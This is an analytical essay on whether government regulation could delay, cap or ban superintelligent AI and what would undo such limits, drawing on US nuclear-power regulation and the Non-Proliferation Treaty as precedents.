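# Can Government Regulation Hold Back Superintelligence, and What Would It Take to Undo It?

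## What would have to be restricted, and the two opposed claims

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that clearly exceeds the best human performance across nearly all intellectual work. Writers on AI have long disagreed about whether governments could hold it back by ordinary means such as statutes, permits and treaties. Some think regulation can slow or stop this technology because it has slowed or stopped others. Others think the companies and governments involved have too much to gain for regulation to work, and that only a political upheaval would hold the technology back. Both predictions rest on premises about firms, states and rules, and past cases provide evidence about those premises.

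The word "superintelligence" has recently become ambiguous. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). That usage covers AI software of any capability, but people who argue about a ban mean something much narrower.

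By the narrower standard, superintelligence did not exist in late 2026, but AI was already outperforming people in much intellectual work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, had thrown the mathematical world into disarray. No country appears to have a law in force that caps how capable a system may become. The closest are bills in the United States and Britain, which legislators had introduced but not passed when Perrigo described them in September in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

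### From chips to users

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in a fairly fixed order. They buy or rent many thousands of specialised chips, which very few suppliers can make, and run them in data centres with enough power. They then train the model in two stages, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as science problems and coding, and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The result is a file of weights, which the developer can use in-house, sell access to, or publish for anyone to download. Throughout this process, developers also run smaller experiments to find better methods.

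A government can step in at the chips, the training run, the research, the release or the use.

Chips and data centres are the most physical of these. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from a research group that collects historical precedents for AI, points out that computing power on this scale is expensive and easy to track. Lawmakers usually regulate it through a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. Such thresholds become less effective as methods improve, because the same ability takes less compute each year. In December 2026 backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, drew attention in *backslashN's Shortform* to Anthropic's disclosure that most of its models that year had used no more than 10^26 operations. The commenter called this really bad news for agreements that depend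 on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more.

At the training stage, a government can require permission before a run starts or limit what the run may produce. Limiting what it produces requires a way to measure the result, and OpenAI favours perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the "loss", which is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only the pretrained model, so a limit on loss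 alone would not restrict abilities added later by reinforcement learning.

Research is harder to see from outside. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what happens inside these labs, while AI is doing more of the work of building its successors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes up 51 per cent. Companies would log every job they run. Dean and Larsen think that logging alone would not withstand determined cheating, but that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

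A simpler rule would restrict only release, barring developers from selling or publishing a model until it passes certain tests. But a developer could keep using the unreleased model internally, perhaps to build the next one, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been published. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release.

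The last stage is use, which governments can regulate through rules for customers and liability for harm. Amodei would keep liability alongside new regulation, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Rules on use can reduce the damage from an existing system but do little to prevent one from being built, so preventing superintelligence requires acting at the earlier stages.

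### Delaying, capping, steering, stopping

People who say law could "constrain" AI may have any of four aims in mind, and evidence that law can achieve one is often poor evidence that it can achieve another.

Delay means that the same systems arrive later. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability, and in November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer may not use a markedly stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tried to estimate the resulting delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In his group's model, a rule that began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar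 work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if kept up throughout. The company also postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this causes a delay of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are highly uncertain, but they show that a rule can hold up a company for weeks while delaying the arrival of dangerous systems by days.

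A cap sets a level that no system may pass. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rule.

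Steering changes how developers build AI systems without limiting how capable those systems become. Amodei's proposals for a federal law include risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, and embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with roughly the same access as an employee. A company could meet all three requirements and still reach superintelligence on schedule.

Stopping superintelligence means prohibiting it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any person or entity in the United States from developing or deploying it, though the bill's legal definition has its own difficulties. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot, an accident serious enough to change policy but not so serious that it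 is too late to act. Amodei rejects this aim and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same week of November 2026, the two most prominent chief executives in the field were both asking for limits, but not for a ban.

### The case that regulation can do it

Four premises carry this argument:

1. A small number of firms and suppliers do the work that matters.
2. States can compel those firms and suppliers.
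3. States can bind rival states by agreement, or slow them without one.
4. Rules can outlast the incentive to break them.

There is good evidence that AI development is concentrated. AI Impacts observes that at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a reference page on the debate, cites McGinnis (2010) for the opposite worry, that someone could do the research in a garage, and Scherer (2015) for the reply that large corporations and governments increasingly do it. So far Scherer has been right about the frontier. When the White House wanted a safety pact in September 2026, it needed six signatures, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. All six are American, though, so the pact left out every Chinese developer.

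AI Impacts argues that a state can apply its law both where the research happens and where the researchers live, and that the United States interprets its jurisdiction broadly. For example, American prosecutors tried Sam Bankman-Fried in the United States after he had moved his cryptocurrency business to the Bahamas. But this legal reach is little evidence of whether a government will use it against its most valuable companies.

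Rival states are the most likely reason for regulation to fail. AI Impacts replies that innovation clusters in a few cities, that these clusters are hard to rebuild, and that when regulation destroys one, it does not usually reappear abroad. Copying is far easier than inventing, so on this view a state that halts its own frontier development also deprives its rivals of something to copy. That would work if the rivals were well behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary.

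To argue that a pause could last, AI Impacts cites precedents in which a technology stood still for about 50 years. Its main example is American nuclear power, where a regulatory ratchet (rules that tighten after accidents and seldom loosen) made new plants uneconomical. It adds that a long pause would partly sustain itself, because capital and talent would leave for other industries and the search for cheaper training methods would slow. The essay admits that most technologies never face such rules, and a list of successes cannot show how often the attempt fails. It also grants that AI is harder to restrict than the precedents, because people can do the research remotely and a finished system can be transferred as software.

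### The case that normal politics cannot

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Governments depend on the AI industry for growth and military strength.
2. Governments race one another, so none will hold back its own developers.
3. Elections, statutes and courts will therefore produce only limits that the industry can live with.
4. A political rupture would produce binding ones.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer gave an early version of the first two in GZERO Media in 2023. He argued that Washington and Beijing each feared the other's lead more than the technology itself, and that private companies controlled AI in any case, so states might fail to contain it even if they wanted to. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes the race more formally. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in every area.) It lists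 four ways a race can end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the rest, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. No participant can stop alone, because each expects the others to rush ahead. Kaushal and Nolan (2015), cited by the LessWrong page, noticed the same problem within a single country, where any project willing to skirt the rules moves faster than those that obey them.

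Keep The Future Human also accuses AI companies of fighting "tooth-and-nail" against substantial regulation, but OpenAI's position in late 2026 complicates that. The company now argues for shared rules, saying that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind, and says that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that doesn't want to slow down alone may welcome a law that slows everyone. But OpenAI's proposal has no threshold, checker or penalty, so it commits the company to very little.

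The step from the third claim to the fourth is the weakest. Bremmer and Keep The Future Human both supply premises for it, but neither draws the conclusion. Bremmer proposed new international bodies, and Keep The Future Human lists agreement among the ways a race can end. The race premise can also be used against the conclusion, because a revolutionary government in Washington would face the same rival in Beijing and have the same reason not to stop first.

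### Two things to overturn

"What would it take to overturn it?" can refer to today's permissive course or to strict limits that do not yet exist.

In the United States, the permissive course consists largely of not passing laws. The administration's July 2025 action plan called for the government to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. A later White House framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as a proposal, would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and it leaves the companies to police themselves. Export controls, disclosure laws and a June 2026 government order partly restrict the companies. Congress could impose a cap without repealing anything in the accord, which mentions future "laws or regulations", but it lacks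 the votes and the will to do so.

A legislature could repeal strict limits, a court could strike them down, an agency could grant waivers or stop enforcing them, or a rival state could break its agreement to observe them. The limits could also remain law but become ineffective, as a compute threshold would if dangerous systems came to need less compute than it allows. AI Impacts thinks that an institution lasts if it survives one generation and persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and that a police state is no better at this than ordinary regulation.

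A ban has to hold every year, whereas governments can abandon a permissive policy at any time until somebody builds superintelligence. If a ban had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. Governments may be able to recover from a failure if they notice it quickly, but not if someone finishes a system before the ban is restored and publishes the weights.

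The claim about upheaval needs a strict definition, since people can call almost any large change an upheaval once it has happened. A political rupture is a break in who holds power, or in the basic rules for gaining and using it, that happens outside the procedures already in force. Revolutions, coups and the collapse of a regime qualify. Elections, however lopsided, do not qualify, and neither do statutes, court rulings, treaties ratified in the usual way, or protest movements that persuade a sitting parliament. A shock alone does not qualify either. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in the LessWrong page's account, suggested that regulation might have to wait for a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes human-level AI evident to the public and to policymakers. A law passed by an existing legislature in response to such a moment would still be ordinary politics.

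A limit is binding if the threat of an enforceable penalty makes a leading developer give up something it would otherwise have done. If a government adopted even one binding cap or ban on frontier AI by ordinary procedure and enforced it over the industry's objection, that would refute the claim that only a rupture can produce one. Failed bills alone would not prove the claim, which would also require cases in which the old order blocked a restriction and the new order that replaced it imposed and successfully enforced it.

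## Nuclear power in the United States: rules that helped stop an industry

American nuclear power is the main precedent for holding AI back by ordinary regulation. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal body then in charge of civilian reactors, projected that they would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. This was already lower than its earlier projections, AI Impacts notes, but the actual share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. According to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study by Jeffrey Heninger, American builders have finished only two of the reactors they have started since 1978, both at the Vogtle site in Georgia.

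No federal law banned new reactors, but Heninger describes what happened as almost a de facto moratorium and blames the safety rules. If he is right, ordinary regulation can stop a major industry without anyone deciding to stop it. But if slow demand and bad management were the main causes, this case is much weaker evidence about what law can do.

### Two permissions and a growing rulebook

American law requires a construction permit to build a power reactor and an operating licence to run one. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the basic licensing rules in 1956, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975. Under this two-step system, a company could spend years building a plant and then fail to get permission to run it.

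Even a licence did not guarantee that a finished plant would go into service. A reader who said he had been the NRC's project manager for Shoreham, a plant on Long Island, described its case in a comment on Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a review of the cost research. According to him, the NRC licensed Shoreham in stages, but the county government and the state governor refused to take part in evacuation planning. The plant ran at 5 per cent power for two days and never went higher.

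Violations were hard to hide because plants took years to build on fixed sites. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) describes how the NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants in this period, and how its standards came to govern steps as small as placing concrete and testing reinforcing bars. The NRC could also withhold a reactor's licence, which was a very strong sanction because a reactor earns nothing until it has one.

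The number of regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count by Komanoff (1981) that Pielke cites. New requirements often applied to plants already under construction, a practice called backfitting, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court decision over the Calvert Cliffs plant forced the Atomic Energy Commission to revise its rules in ways that affected 88 reactors.

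Some of the new rules had good reasons. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* gives the example of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned a room full of cables. But the rules nearly always became stricter, and Heninger is unsure what drove this regulatory ratchet. The NRC may have had no incentive to get plants built, since the public blames a regulator for an accident but rarely for a plant that was never built. Anti-nuclear activists may also have pursued delay as a strategy. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how campaigners against the Diablo Canyon and Seabrook plants became experts in each plant's faults and in regulatory law.

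### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down and released radioactive gases. Wikipedia's *Three Mile Island accident* ranks it as the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though nobody has conclusively traced a death to it. More rules and stricter enforcement followed.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 with those finished before it. In Pielke's summary, the median overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, was 2.8 times higher for the reactors still under construction, and the median construction time was 2.2 times longer. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the accident, because the plants still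 unfinished in 1979 would have included projects that were already in trouble.

The decline began before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it, as did most of the growth in regulatory guides that Komanoff counted. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) nevertheless conclude in a draft paper that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. These findings are compatible if the industry was already losing orders and the accident ended its remaining growth.

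Some people expect an AI disaster to have a similar effect. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong post, contrasts Three Mile Island with the covid pandemic, which killed millions but led to little new regulation. The post argues that this is because a pandemic looks like a natural event, while the public can blame a company for a meltdown. Commenters reasonably objected that experts might argue for a year about whether an AI had caused the disaster, and that the United States could prevent American meltdowns without anyone else's cooperation.

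When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the United States already had an agency with authority over every reactor site, extensive rules and an organised opposition, so the accident only had to strengthen a system that already existed. AI has no comparable licensing agency, so after an AI accident Congress would have to create one before public alarm faded.

### What made reactors so expensive

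American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. By the late 1970s, plants of the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months, and costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt for plants completed after the Three Mile Island accident.

Manufactured products normally get cheaper as companies gain practice making them. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate a learning rate of −115 per cent for 107 American nuclear plants, which means that cost rose to about 2.15 times its previous level with each doubling of total capacity. Differences between reactor designs don't explain the increase, because costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of the four the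 first plant was the cheapest.

The same study offers the best evidence on how much of the increase came from regulation. It split the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and followed them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the rise. The government cost database it used lists new safety rules, rework, preoccupation with inspections and low morale as causes, but does not show how much each contributed.

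Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff directly interrupting or slowing the work, about 30 per cent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. A survey of workers found they were unproductive for 75 per cent of scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

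The 30 per cent figure is a low estimate of regulation's role in the containment building, since safety goals also shaped the redesign and constant rule changes may have damaged morale. The containment's direct costs made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole reactor.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains many of the cancellations. American generating capacity more than quadrupled between 1955 and 1975, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, and that growth encouraged utilities to order very large plants. When growth slowed, utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report to Congress, listed uncertain demand first among the financial risks of a new plant, ahead of capital costs, operating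 problems, regulation and public opposition. But slower growth in demand doesn't explain why a plant of the same design needed so many more hours of labour.

Interest makes every delay more expensive, though it can't explain a rise in overnight costs, which exclude it by definition. A dollar borrowed at 10 per cent at the start of a project grows to a debt of $1.61 after five years and $3.14 after twelve. Regulators who added years to a project when interest rates were high therefore added far more to the final bill than the cost of the extra concrete.

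Cheap gas came too late to have stopped construction in the 1970s. It matters more for recent closures. Physics Today lists historically low gas prices among the reasons for planned reactor retirements.

**Poor management** clearly mattered too. The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank behind the Lovering study, points to St. Lucie-2 in Florida, one of the last American reactors finished in that era. Its builders took only six years and spent about $3,100 per kilowatt, so a competent builder could evidently still succeed under the stricter rules.

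The attempted revival went badly for similar reasons. The owners of the VC Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The two Vogtle units cost about $35 billion, against an initial estimate of $14 billion. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that attributes the overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and a workforce with no recent experience. The workforce lacked experience because of the 30-year break in building, so a long halt can keep holding an industry back after the original cause has weakened.

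Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the cost increase and a larger part of the uncertainty. Demand for electricity then grew slowly, so utilities had little reason to accept either. If utilities had urgently needed new plants, regulation alone might not have stopped the industry.

### The countries that kept building

Lovering and colleagues collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the United States was an outlier. France took a fairly steady 65 to 90 months to build each reactor in its first large series, and its costs rose mainly when it moved to more complex designs. South Korea chose one standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Its overnight costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for its first commercial reactor to about $1,700 for two started in 1997, before rising slightly.

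*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) disputes much of this. The South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body has audited them. South Korea is also the only one of the seven countries where costs appear to have declined in the modern era. The French figures omit €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. These are serious criticisms of the claim that nuclear power does not tend to become more expensive. They give less support to the idea that the American experience was typical, since including the €10 billion raises the French total by only about 14 per cent.

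China is the most important comparison. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that China's nuclear construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. They credit China's domestic suppliers, stable rules and state support.

All these governments regulated their reactors, but they also wanted them built. The French government launched its programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and state-owned companies in France, South Korea and China could apply lessons from one project to the next. A licensing system may therefore not restrain AI by itself. A government that sees AI as essential to national strength could license it as France licensed reactors, with stable rules and quick approvals.

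Italy and Germany are better examples than the United States of democracies deliberately refusing a valuable technology through ordinary politics. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011. Germany decided on a gradual exit, reversed that decision, and then, after the 2011 Fukushima accident, committed to closing its plants. Heninger cites an estimate that shutting half of the German plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution.

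### Heninger's precedent

Heninger begins by using nuclear power to argue against people who think that a long halt to AI would require a global police state. Regulators made nuclear power uneconomical while the rest of society carried on, and the United States started and finished no new plant from 1978 until 2023. Someone who learned in 1978 that this would happen might have expected the cause to be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

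This part of the argument is sound, but it depends on how easily the country could do without the technology. Heninger estimates that replacing coal with cheaper nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year. That is about 4 per cent of total electricity sales, and the saving almost disappears if nuclear power replaces gas instead. Air pollution and carbon emissions did greater harm, but most of the people affected didn't know they were being harmed. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no close substitute for it, and its companies and army would know that.

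He also claims that innovation did not simply move abroad. Countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970, and even China's experimental reactors follow old Western ones. China's small molten-salt reactor is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969, and another Chinese design is based on a German reactor that began running in 1967.

Construction continued abroad, however. China had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and more than 30 under construction, and Liu and colleagues expect it to overtake American capacity by 2030. Old designs may also have persisted only because they worked well enough. Heninger's evidence is encouraging if superintelligence requires discoveries that only a few American laboratories can make. If it mainly requires more chips and existing methods, other countries could keep building after the United States stops, as China did with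 reactors.

Heninger also lists other technologies that existing institutions have held back:

- Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, although no law explicitly forbids it.
- Regulators have almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.
- Only one researcher, in China, has genetically modified humans, and the authorities arrested him.
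- Nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers or developed Project Orion, a spacecraft that nuclear explosions would propel.
- Treaties and taboos restrict nuclear and biological weapons, though the Soviet Union signed a ban on the latter and kept developing them.

He adds two stranger cases. The Ming dynasty decided to end its great voyages in the early 1400s, and the 1982 antitrust break-up of the American telephone monopoly scattered the researchers at Bell Labs.

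The list shows many forms of restraint, but some entries are much stronger evidence than others. It is hard to tell whether any government badly wanted cloned soldiers, so their absence is weak evidence of a strong prohibition. The weapons on the list are more comparable to superintelligence because a rival could gain from them, but Heninger calls the nuclear evidence mixed and admits that the Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons.

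### Loosening the rules

The trend toward stricter regulation has recently reversed. Congress started the main changes with a 2019 law that required new licensing rules for advanced reactors. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 then required the NRC to make its reviews more efficient and create a faster process for new reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). On 23 May 2025, President Trump issued four executive orders on nuclear power. One, Executive Order 14300, directed the NRC to review all its regulations and prepare to license small reactors in large numbers.

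A year later, the NRC (2026) reported that it had finalised 5 of 27 planned rules and published proposals for 7 more. One of the year's final rules relaxes the requirements for hearings on licence applications. In March 2026, the NRC completed a new licensing route called Part 53. Officials told Nuclear Engineering International that it should cut reviews to 18 months or less. The same month, the NRC adopted what the American Nuclear Society described as a leaner inspection programme.

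The NRC is also reconsidering two principles that underlie the ratchet. It has long relied on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, and it expects operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Together, these principles mean that a regulator can nearly always find a further reduction to ask for.

The NRC has since approved construction of TerraPower's advanced reactor at Kemmerer, and then of the Tennessee Valley Authority's small reactor at Clinch River after a review that the NRC (2026) said took 14 months. In November 2026 it approved four small reactors at the site of a Dow chemical plant in Long Mott, Texas. It also allowed the Palisades plant to restart, the first time it had returned a plant to operation from decommissioning.

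Electricity demand from data centres helped create the pressure to loosen the rules, and AI companies now buy nuclear power. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) opposes the loosening and accuses the government of undermining nuclear safety rules for the sake of AI. It cites a forecast that generative AI will raise data-centre power demand by 160 per cent by 2030. But data centres can't be the whole explanation. Congress passed the first reform in 2019, before the boom in generative AI, and Long Mott would supply power and steam to a chemical works. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called Executive Order 14300 "the catalyst", while the chief executive of the company that designed the Long Mott reactors also credited six years of reforms by Congress.

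The government loosened these restrictions through statutes, executive orders and agency rules, without political upheaval. Reactors still need a licence. The restrictions had lasted for more than forty years, but for much of that time few customers were pressing for new reactors, whereas a limit on superintelligence would face strong commercial and military pressure from the start.

It is too early to know whether easier licensing will bring the industry back. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that the NRC finished its review of Long Mott in 18 months. The plant still needs an operating licence, and Dow has not decided whether to build it. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and says the choice will depend partly on whether it can afford the capital cost.

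## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspections, sanctions and force

The American reactor rules applied to companies under one government. Preventing superintelligence would also mean restraining rival governments. The best-known attempt to do that with a dangerous technology is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

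### The bargain

The treaty counts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country that joins promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises its right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article VI has no deadline, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons.

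The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely instead of letting it expire.

### How inspection works

States without the bomb must accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. A state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it. Plant operators then keep accounts, which the state forwards to Vienna. For each plant and period, the agency calculates the "material unaccounted for":

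material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The gap between the nuclear material recorded in a plant's accounts and the material actually there should be close to zero. Inspectors visit the plants to check the accounts. They count and weigh items, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency worries about any gap approaching a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors normally aim to check material close to weapons grade every month.

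Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, its records could show 80 kg missing when no one has taken any. That is enough for ten bombs, so the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

These checks cover only what a state has declared. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states also report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for stray particles of uranium. More than 140 states have a protocol in force.

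When a state breaks its obligations, the IAEA's 35-country board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto either.

### Why uranium is easier to control than knowledge

The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades. The hard part is getting fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr contains about 4.5 per cent, and a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to that level takes a plant with many centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. The alternative is plutonium, which requires a reactor and a chemical plant to extract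 it from the used fuel.

Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a few kinds of large, expensive facilities. Nobody can copy a kilogram of uranium, and handling it leaves traces that inspectors can find years later.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so North Korea is the only country to have joined it, left and built a bomb.

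The gap between forecast and outcome is large, but the treaty explains only part of it. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan gave them less need for a bomb of their own, and many countries never wanted one. The treaty probably helped most with undecided countries, because it gave them some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build a bomb either.

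### Iraq: a secret programme beside the declared one

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without finding anything wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that American scientists had used in the 1940s. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack pushed Iraq into a larger and better-hidden programme.

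Routine inspections did not uncover the programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it to accept far more intrusive searches. A defector and overhead images pointed inspectors towards the calutrons, and a team photographed the machines leaving a site on trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors also found that Iraq had begun a crash effort to use its declared reactor fuel in a bomb.

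Enforcement was very successful in this case. Over the next few years, inspectors destroyed the main facilities and removed the weapons-usable material. But Iraq had accepted these inspections under a ceasefire after its defeat, and few states would accept such terms voluntarily. The inspectors left in 1998, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly over claims that Iraq had revived the programme. IAEA inspectors had returned by then and reported no evidence of a revival, but the governments that wanted to invade did not accept their findings. Investigators confirmed after the invasion that there had been no revival.

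### North Korea: caught early, never stopped

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. This time the accounting revealed a discrepancy. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed what looked like hidden waste sites. When the agency asked to see them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

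North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before the withdrawal took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of a separate, secret effort to enrich uranium and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

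The Security Council imposed no sanctions over North Korea's withdrawal. It did so only in 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb, and its later sanctions did not prevent five more nuclear tests. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Inspectors had detected the violation 13 years before the first test, so the outside powers knew enough to act, but a war would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, at great risk.

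### South Africa: giving up the bomb

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its white-minority government had not joined the treaty when a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert in 1977. Diplomatic pressure stopped the test, and the UN imposed an arms embargo over apartheid and South Africa's attacks on its neighbours. South Africa still built six bombs.

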